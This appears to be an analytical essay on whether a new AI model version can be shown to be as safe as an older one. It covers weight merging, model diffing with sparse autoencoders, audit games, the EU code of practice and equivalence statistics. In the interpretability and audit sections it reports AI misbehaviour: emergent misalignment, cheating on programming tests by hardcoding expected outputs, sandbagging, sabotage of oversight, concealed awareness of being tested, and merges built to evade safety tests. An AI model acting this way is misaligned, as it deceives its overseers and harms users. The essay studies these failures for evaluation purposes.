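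To sort all 100 copies, they used the convexity gap, a stricter measure than the barrier height. It is the greatest barrier height on any part of the line between two models. Suppose the error at five evenly spaced points along the line is 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The barrier height between the ends is 0, because no blend does worse than the ends. But between the second and fourth points, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and falls back to 0.1, so the convexity gap is 0.3.

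Grouping the copies by their convexity gaps on the ordinary test produced two clusters. On the HANS items where shared words mislead, the 12 copies in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6%, and those in the larger cluster averaged 30.1%. The copies in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar but tended toward a different shortcut, treating a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it. This shortcut fails on "If the doctor called, the lawyer left", which does not imply that the doctor called.

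An evaluator with only the weights and the ordinary test could therefore have found two kinds of copy, but would still have needed a test like HANS to learn how they differed.

Juneja and colleagues caution that the clusters also differed on the ordinary test, where they averaged 84.4% and 83.9%. That gap is small, but it is larger than the standard deviation within each cluster, which was about 0.2 points. They also used the same ordinary items to form the clusters and to score them. They still think the shortcut is the better explanation, partly because the two clusters overlapped less on HANS than on the ordinary test. But in a second task, recognizing paraphrases, ordinary scores separated the clusters more cleanly than scores on unfamiliar items did.

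The pattern may not hold for later models. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, showed barriers of similar size without clear clusters. Among the BERT copies, the distance between the weights also predicted HANS scores well, so an evaluator might not need to average the weights.

### Does a failed average mean a different mechanism?

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) say that two models use similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. For example, replacing the backgrounds of animal photographs should lower the performance of a model that relies on the background, but not of one that recognizes animals by shape. They conjecture that if two models perform well on the same data but every straight line between them crosses a barrier, even after allowing for reordered neurons and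 similar symmetries, their mechanisms must differ.

The paper proves this for a simple network with one hidden layer and tests it on larger image classifiers. One experiment added a small box to some CIFAR-10 training images, and the box's position gave away the correct label. Models trained with and without the boxes relied on different cues, and averaging their weights failed even after matching their neurons. A curved path between the two sets of weights avoided the rise in loss found on the straight path.

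The researchers also tried to break a model's dependence on the box by fine-tuning it on 2,500 images without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning with small steps, which tends to leave a model linearly connected to its starting point, gave 75.8% accuracy on images without boxes. A method that created a barrier between the old and new weights, and also rewarded the model for ignoring the box, gave 74.1%. When boxes appeared in random positions, the first model's accuracy fell to 17.5%, while the second's was 73.4%. The first model still relied on the box, even though the two had scored almost the same on images without boxes.

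Lubana and colleagues say that models with different mechanisms might still average well, particularly if the mechanisms are about equally complex, so a successful merge doesn't show that two models work alike. If the conjecture holds, a failed merge shows that some change to the inputs would affect the two models differently, but not which change or whether it matters for safety. Lubana and colleagues define a mechanism by behavior on altered inputs, so someone who judges models by behavior can accept the definition and treat a failed merge as a reason to write more tests.

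### Merging in commercial models

Developers already use merging to build products. The AI company Cohere trained separate expert models for different skills and merged them into Command A, a model with 111 billion weights. According to *Command A* (2025), the merged model scored on average 1.8% below the best expert, with the largest losses in code. The paper calls merging "a coarse operation" and reports that a short round of further training recovered much of the loss. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar approach for a company's internal model. Long training in one domain had made each expert worse at general tasks, so the developers trained three experts from a common starting point and merged them.

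Average scores can hide losses on individual items after merging, as they do after ordinary updates. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) therefore measures consistency, the share of items an expert model got right that the merged model also gets right. It gives examples of correct answers and appropriate refusals that disappeared after ordinary merging.

### Merges that restore safety

Merging can repair some of the damage that fine-tuning does. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on conversations between patients and doctors. The model then gave harmful answers to 30.06% of one set of dangerous instructions, up from 0%. They averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, choosing the proportions that worked best on medical questions. The rate of harmful answers fell to 0.32%, and the model's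 medical answers resembled the doctors' at least as closely as before merging.

The choice of merging method affected safety. Two methods more elaborate than simple averaging gave similar medical scores but left the rate of harmful answers at 5.61% and 5.76%. On a second set of dangerous instructions, the rate was 4.06% with simple averaging and more than 23% with the other two. A hospital that chose a method by medical quality alone could easily have picked one of the less safe ones. Farn and colleagues tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks.

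Djuhera and colleagues, whose merging method also reversed safety losses from math training, found that the choice of layers to merge affects both math accuracy and safety. They merge a layer with its safer counterpart when fine-tuning has moved its weights in a direction that departs from the original safety training. When they instead selected layers of Llama 3.1 by how far the weights had moved, math accuracy was 42.1% rather than 78.5%, and the rate of harmful answers was about twice as high.

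A merged model can even be safer than its safest component. In *LED-Merging* (2025), attacks succeeded 28.25% of the time against a safety-trained version of Llama 2 13B. Merging it with specialized models lowered the rate to 4% with the study's own method but raised it to 35% with task arithmetic, a common method that adds up the weight changes from each model's fine-tuning.

### Merges that weaken it

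Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged chat models with their base models to reduce the overconfidence that chat training causes. Many of the merged models were both more accurate and less overconfident than the original chat model. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B. Higher scores are better in every column except hazardous knowledge, which measures how much the model knows about subjects such as biological weapons.

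| Share of chat model in the blend | Safety on toxic language | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 42.4 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 41.4 | 76.2 |
| All (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 39.8 | 77.1 |

With a tenth of the base model mixed in, the blend followed instructions almost as well as the chat model and scored slightly higher on knowledge, but its safety score fell by 28 points, to 58. This drop would have been hard to predict from the two models' separate scores. A system that sent nine in ten requests to the chat model and the rest to the base model would have an expected safety score of about 82.

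Hazardous knowledge hardly changed, but it had little room to change, since the chat model already had about as much of it as the base model. Hu and colleagues argue that a blend adds no new risk, because the base model is public and so sets a floor for safety. In their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, however, every blend scored one to three points below the base model on toxic language, and so below both of its components. The gap is small, but it counts against assuming that a merged model must fall between its components.

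Merging can also reduce safety when both original models have had safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma 3 model. They trained one to rate medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, which it did correctly 77.0% of the time, and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which it did 88.0% of the time. They then merged the two in equal parts by four standard methods. All four merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but none rated harmfulness correctly more than 12.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

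The two kinds of training had changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the changes did not oppose each other. But refusal training had used far more examples and had changed each layer four to five times as much. Choudhary and colleagues think this difference in size explains most of the result. When they retrained the refusal model on fewer examples, three methods still failed at rating harm. The fourth reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The study covers only one small model and one pair of skills, but a hospital might well want a model that both refuses dangerous requests and rates urgency, and testing refusals alone wouldn't reveal the loss of the second skill.

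The amount of training each component received also affects how the merged model behaves. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), four-billion-weight models merged by simple averaging refused at most 25% of harmful requests. A method called TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts among the rest, raised this to 68.5% when the components had trained three times as long as usual. According to the study, a procedure that chooses components by accuracy may also leave out the safety-trained one.

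Even a test of the merged model can be too easy to reveal differences. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) reports that two models can look the same on a fixed set of harmful prompts but differ greatly when an attacker adapts to each model's answers. The effect of merging on the fixed tests also depended on the base model.

### What tests of the components establish

Testing each component doesn't establish limits on how the merged model will behave, even on the tested inputs, because the merged model is a new network with its own function. A component's failure on a test is no better a guide to the merged model's behavior than its success would be. Farn and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave many harmful answers, but the merged model gave almost none.

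Tests of the separate models would be more informative if the hospital kept both models instead of averaging their weights, and chose one at random, with equal probability, to answer each message. If one model gave harmful answers to 2% of patients' messages and the other to 4%, the overall rate would be 3%. The hospital could calculate this rate from the separate ones, but it would have to store two models instead of one.

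With averaged weights, the hospital could make such a calculation only if it knew how the components' internals fit together. Averaging two identical sets of weights gives the same model again. Models descended from the same base model usually avoid the swapped-neuron problem, but the BERT clusters and the Gemma blends show that they can still have others. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) also demonstrates that an attacker can build models that pass safety tests separately but fail them once merged.

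The hospital can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing the merged model directly, which takes no more work than testing one component. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends both standard safety tests and deliberate attacks. Ainsworth and colleagues recommend checking whether a merged model has forgotten rare kinds of example, which for the hospital might be uncommon emergencies. Testing the components is still useful, because comparing their results with the merged model's shows which correct answers and refusals the merge has lost.

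The test result applies only to one combination of components, proportions and merging method. Suppose the hospital's merged model passes, and the developer then replaces one component with a new version that has the same test scores. The hospital would need to merge and test again, because the new version may merge less well with the other component.

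## Whether internal measurements show which differences matter

If a hospital waits for tests to reveal how its new model differs from the old one, it will find the difference only if someone has written the right test. Comparing the two models' internals might reveal it sooner. To do this, an evaluator has to detect a change, identify it, and predict how it will affect the model's behavior. Researchers have made the most progress on detection, which is easy to mistake for progress on prediction.

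### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model.

They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Their test has 44 questions, and an AI grader counts an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or unethical. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on good advice in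 the same areas did not have this effect.

To see what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Apart from a constant,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_N d_N,

where h is the list of numbers that makes up the layer's activity, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and aᵢ is how active that feature is. Training makes the sum match h as closely as possible while keeping nearly every aᵢ at zero. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) takes two features to describe with the first two patterns, but only one with the last, since it equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The dictionary for GPT-4o's middle layer had 2.1 million features.

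Comparing the internals of two models to find what training altered is known as model diffing. Wang and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies on the 44 questions and calculated how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the models with these features. They added a feature to GPT-4o's activity to see whether misbehavior appeared, and subtracted it from the misaligned copies to see whether misbehavior went away, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. This left the ten features with the strongest control over misalignment.
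4. They read the texts on which those ten were most active to work out what each one stood for.

The most powerful feature was called the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Adding it to GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misbehavior. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm.

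Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a character who would give such advice. That character would also behave badly on other subjects. Consistent with this explanation, some reasoning models referred to personas such as a "bad boy" in their written reasoning after training that rewarded bad answers.

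### A warning at 5%

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Models began giving misaligned answers to the 44 questions when 25% of the health advice was bad, or when 75% of the code was. The toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when the model still gave 0% misaligned answers on the test. An evaluator with only the test would have treated that model as equivalent to one trained on clean data.

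The rise shows that training had moved the model in a direction that leads to misbehavior if it goes further, but not that the model trained on 5% bad data would harm anyone. We have some reason to suspect a hidden fault at that level, because in *Conditional misalignment* models trained on 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when a request resembled the bad examples. But that was a separate experiment, so it doesn't establish whether the feature's rise in GPT-4o marked the same fault.

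A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems gives stronger evidence. It also scored 0% on the 44 questions, and its toxic persona feature was more active than before the training. Wang and colleagues also ran other tests and found that such training increased deception, invented facts and sabotage of oversight. The internal difference between models with equal scores accompanied a difference in behavior, though a developer who had run the deception tests would have found the behavioral difference without a sparse autoencoder.

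Across advice and code, the rise in the feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The separation is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had picked the feature partly for its rise in nine of the misaligned models. They also acknowledge that their conditions were favorable. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, a grader could easily recognize it, and they had questions that reliably produced it. They compared models before and after a short round of fine-tuning on narrow data, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes. A new version of a commercial product goes through much longer and more varied training.

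Wang and colleagues tried relaxing one of these conditions by comparing the models on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most. Someone who didn't know what was wrong would have had to read through all 100 and recognize the important ones. They don't know how well the steering step would work without questions that bring out the misbehavior.

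### Large shifts and large effects

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that how much a feature changes in such a comparison doesn't show how much to worry about it. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or computer security advice, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out.

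Most of the 200 features that had risen furthest concerned matters unrelated to safety, such as the structure of a conversation. Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the features and chose about 30 per model that sounded relevant, such as those for manipulation or for requests to ignore restrictions. Steering with these caused misalignment in 20% of cases. How far a feature had shifted was unrelated to how much misbehavior it caused.

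A feature's meaning was a better guide to its effect. In three of the models, features picked at random from the same 200 produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen for their meaning. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, linked to requests for an "evil" assistant, produced them 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning itself. So describing a difference helps predict its effect, although most features that sound dangerous do little.

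Steering is also limited because a feature may be able to produce a behavior without being the reason a particular model has it. For example, steering with the features that best caused misbehavior in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 couldn't reliably remove it from the fine-tuned copies.

Researchers also disagree about how to describe what harmful fine-tuning does. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that it strengthens a dark character and also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a morality questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave an extreme answer (0 or 5) 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. In a large Qwen model, the internal activity for different characters also varied along fewer directions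 after training on insecure code, most clearly in the last layers.

None of the four models tested on general knowledge showed a statistically detectable loss, so a knowledge test would not have revealed the change. But the questionnaire revealed it from outputs alone, and part of the change also appeared after harmless fine-tuning. An evaluator who had detected the internal change could reasonably describe it as either a new dominant character or a blurring of all the characters, and the two descriptions suggest different tests to run next.

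### Traces of narrow training

It is much easier to identify what has changed in a model when the training was narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and took the average difference in middle-layer activity over the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the difference indicated what the fine-tuning was about. They translated the difference into related words, and also added it to the model's activity while the model wrote. With the difference added, a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, answered a request for a joke about a barista with "cozy cat coffee".

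Minder and colleagues applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An AI agent had to work out what each model had been trained for, and it could question both versions of the model. When it also had the words and the steered answers, it did more than twice as well at naming the general purpose, and more than 30 times as well on specific details, as agents that could only chat.

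These margins are probably more informative about narrow fine-tuning than about models in general. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns whatever all the training examples share. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces mostly disappeared, though in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well. If the hospital fine-tuned the model only on its own appointment messages, such a comparison might show what the model had learned. Comparing two of the developer's own releases, which are trained on a broad mixture of data, could show much less.

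Such work may not require a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model directly with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. They also examined models after unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which may be why further training can bring it back.

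### Models with different designs

Matching neurons one to one works only if the new model descends from the old. If the hospital changes supplier, the two models may have different numbers of layers and neurons. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) introduces a method for this case. It builds on the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both models. An ordinary crosscoder tends to pair a feature that only one model has with something roughly similar in the other. The new version reserves separate parts of the dictionary for features found in only one model.

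The method compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature in Qwen for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing the feature made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. A feature found only in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying that feature made the model treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as protected by copyright.

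Steering tests need to both amplify and suppress a feature. Amplifying one feature in Llama made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so there is little sign that the feature shapes what Llama normally writes. An auditor who only amplified features would have reported a bias that users may never encounter.

Anthropic presents the method as a screening tool. A single comparison can produce thousands of features, and perhaps only a small fraction of them correspond to real risks. The method found the party feature in all five repeated attempts, but the researchers went looking after earlier findings that a Chinese model refused questions on such topics, so the problem was not entirely unknown. They suggest that the method might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. That is reasonable to try, but they had not yet applied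 the method to any frontier model.

### Flat measurements and misleading scores

An internal measurement can also stay the same while behavior changes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model, OLMo 2 1B, through 13 stages of training that rewarded correct answers to school math problems. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. At each stage, they planted mistakes in the model's worked solutions and trained a probe to detect them from the model's internal activity. For one type of mistake, the probe scored between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This variation was within the margin of error, and scores for two other types of mistake were similarly stable.

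The model had improved, but these probes detected no improvement in how it represented errors. When Bangera and Gupta looked at the final answer instead of the steps before it, a probe distinguished early versions of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93. Training had changed the model's internals, but an evaluator who relied on the first probes would have missed the change.

The experiment covers one small model and one kind of problem, and the improvement was modest. Bangera and Gupta also gave the model 256 attempts per problem and found that the share it could solve rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the knowledge was there from the start, but the rise is three problems out of 128.

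One might try to avoid the problem of where to look by summarizing all of a layer's activity in one similarity score. Such scores have faults of their own. CKA, the measure that Brown and colleagues used on the BERT copies, gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which needn't be what matters most. Suppose a layer in the hospital's old model has two neurons that vary independently. One tracks the subject of a message and has a variance of 100. The other tracks whether the patient is in danger and has a variance of 1. If an update silences the danger neuron, the CKA between the old layer and the new one is

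100² / (√10,001 × 100) ≈ 0.99995.

Now suppose that the update instead multiplies the danger neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. Every output stays the same, but the neuron's variance rises to 100, and the CKA is

(100² + 10²) / (√10,001 × √20,000) ≈ 0.71.

The update that destroys the danger signal gets an almost perfect score, while the update that changes no output looks drastic. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have thousands of neurons. A low score would be hard to interpret anyway, because Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly equal outputs can have very dissimilar representations.

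### Audits with and without internal access

The fairest test of tools for examining a model's internals is an audit in which researchers hide something in a model and count how often auditors find it. In a 2025 audit game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden tendency to exploit flaws in scoring, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could see only outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Human auditors are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again, so later studies use AI investigators.

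In AuditBench, internal tools helped only on the easiest models, and the best black-box tools did better overall. Individual cases help explain why. Some models had learned to oppose AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about policy and discover the behavior in 8 runs. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes internal activity in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

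Another behavior was praising everything that Anthropic's researchers did while treating other users normally. No internal tool helped the investigator find this, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

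In a third case, the investigator had useful evidence but failed to use it. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It also occurs with evidence from outside the model's internals. The investigator read a plain summary of a model's rising enthusiasm and mistook it for sycophancy. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might have done better.

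Internal tools can also mislead. When an investigator used one that steered models toward honesty, its success rate was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% using chat alone. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the huge advantage that Minder and colleagues found. One reason may be that their agent could compare each model with the one it came from, while none of AuditBench's internal tools makes that comparison. Another may be the training data, because internal tools helped on AuditBench models trained on documents about the behavior but not on those trained on examples of it mixed half and half with ordinary conversations. That is roughly the expected result if mixing removes the traces, but the two groups differ in other ways too, so this second explanation is a guess. The hospital's situation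 does resemble the more encouraging study by Minder and colleagues in one way, because the old model is available for comparison.

### Putting activity into words

Several groups are trying to move beyond lists of features by having models describe internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. If the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. AI investigators were better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model when they had these descriptions, in some cases without seeing its training data. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus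 4.6 before release, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so.

The training rewards a description only for how well the second copy can rebuild the activity from it, not directly for being true. The researchers therefore checked their main cases with other methods.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, come closer to predicting the effect of a change. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, most of them not made for safety research, and measured how each differed from its original on 1,523 harmful prompts. They then trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model report whether it has become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence. The add-on worked to some extent on models and categories it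 had not been trained on, and generally worked better when it received the change in activity as a separate input.

That is close to the warning about unintended side effects that the hospital wants. But the add-on was trained on the results of behavioral tests, so its forecasts can't cover what patients will write any better than those tests do. Yoshida and colleagues propose it as a first check that requires few resources, before a full evaluation.

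### The change of priorities at Anthropic

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues.

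One of the reasons Lindsey gives is that evaluators have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team also has to explain incidents, including attacks by its models on real computer systems, and what a model was "thinking" when it acted is a question about its internals.

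Lindsey argues that as a model's written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor its internal activity. But needing such tools doesn't show that they work, and in AuditBench they often didn't help.

The most convincing results so far come from following an internal finding with a behavioral test. The Google DeepMind post describes an example from the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but when the interpretability team subtracted its internal pattern for recognizing a test, misaligned behavior appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Subtracting a pattern may itself disturb a model, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use. Still, the team identified an internal difference and showed that it affected the model's behavior, which few of the other studies do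 for a fault that nobody had planted.

A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet can't repeat this analysis, because it has no access to the weights. But it can ask the developer whether anyone compared the internals of the two versions, which features changed, and how suppressing those features affected the answers.

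## What a claim of equivalence can state in a safety evaluation

Under a European code of practice, a developer that shows a new model is no more dangerous than an older one can skip part of its safety evaluation. The code explains how companies building the most advanced general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request access to a model, fine its developer up to 3% of global annual turnover, or ask the developer to withdraw it, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

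### The conditions in the European code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger such as a biological attack or the loss of human control over a model. A new model might therefore meet the standard for the risk of cyberattacks but not for the risk of manipulation.

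The reference model must either have been on the market before July 10, 2025, when the code appeared, or have passed the code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
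- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

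The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. The reasoning is sound for dangers that depend on ability. If Sonnet has less knowledge of virology than Opus, an attacker can't get more expert help from it than from Opus.

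However, benchmarks of ability are a poor guide to which requests a model will refuse. When Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 model on school math, it became more harmful but its scores on general tests hardly changed, so it could easily have met the benchmark condition. The condition about known differences would exclude it only if the developer had retested its refusals or accepted that published research on fine-tuning gave reasonable grounds for concern. This wording favors careless developers over careful ones, because a developer that hasn't looked for a difference doesn't know of one.

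### When an update ends the old verdict

The code also requires a new assessment when a change seriously weakens the case for accepting a model's risks. Such changes can include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, and new uses. A developer who makes such a change deliberately must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model, but can reuse earlier work that still applies.

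METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns these requirements into a template for a hypothetical developer. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The template suggests brief tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or goes to new teams. A material change in abilities, tendencies or settings would require a full assessment.

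Companies also make safety claims that cover models they haven't yet built or tested separately. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research and development was very low. In its original review of that report, METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

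Extending a verdict to less capable models makes sense when the danger is that a model could automate research. But any weakness in the evidence about the original model also weakens the verdict on the less capable one. OpenAI had a firmer basis for extending GPT-5.5's results to GPT-5.5 Pro, because the two have the same weights.

### Testing for equivalence

Developers often support a claim that two models are equally safe by reporting that they found no statistically significant difference. This means that chance could plausibly explain the difference they observed. Small tests often give this result even when the models do differ. Suppose an evaluator gives each model 100 prompts, and the old model answers one harmfully and the new model five. The new model's rate is five times as high, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.21). An evaluator who wanted this result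 could make it more likely by using fewer prompts.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least some margin, and requires the data to rule this out. Ciaperoni and colleagues make the threshold for a behavioral shift depend on what is being measured and how people will use the model. The hospital's choice of margin is partly ethical. If the hospital answers 200,000 messages a year, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 1,000 additional harmful replies. It has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterward it could always pick one wide enough for the new model to pass.

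Suppose the hospital sets the margin at half a point and gives each model 1,000 prompts. The old model answers 10 harmfully and the new one 15, so their rates are p₁ = 1.0% and p₂ = 1.5%. With n prompts per model, the approximate upper limit on the increase, at 95% confidence, is

(p₂ − p₁) + 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

This comes to 1.3 percentage points, or about 2,600 more harmful replies a year. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the new model fails the equivalence test because the limit exceeds the margin.

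Strictly, this is a non-inferiority test, since it checks only whether the new model is worse. A full equivalence test also limits how much better the new model can be. The hospital doesn't need that limit for harm, but it should measure helpfulness separately, because a model that refused every message might pass the harm test.

Passing can take many prompts. If both models have a true harm rate of 1%, the hospital needs about 4,900 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below half a percentage point. Halving the margin quadruples that number. These figures assume the two models' answers are independent. If both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, a paired analysis needs fewer prompts.

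Likewise, the extremism scores in OpenAI's August 2026 comparison couldn't have shown that the models were within two points of each other, however many prompts OpenAI had used, because the observed difference was 3.7 points.

### What a thousand clean trials show

Sometimes a model passes every trial. As in Kalai's scheme, a model with failure rate p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

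p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 trials, the limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. The hospital would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses. If both of its models pass all 1,000 trials, one might never fail while the other fails nearly 3,000 times in a million.

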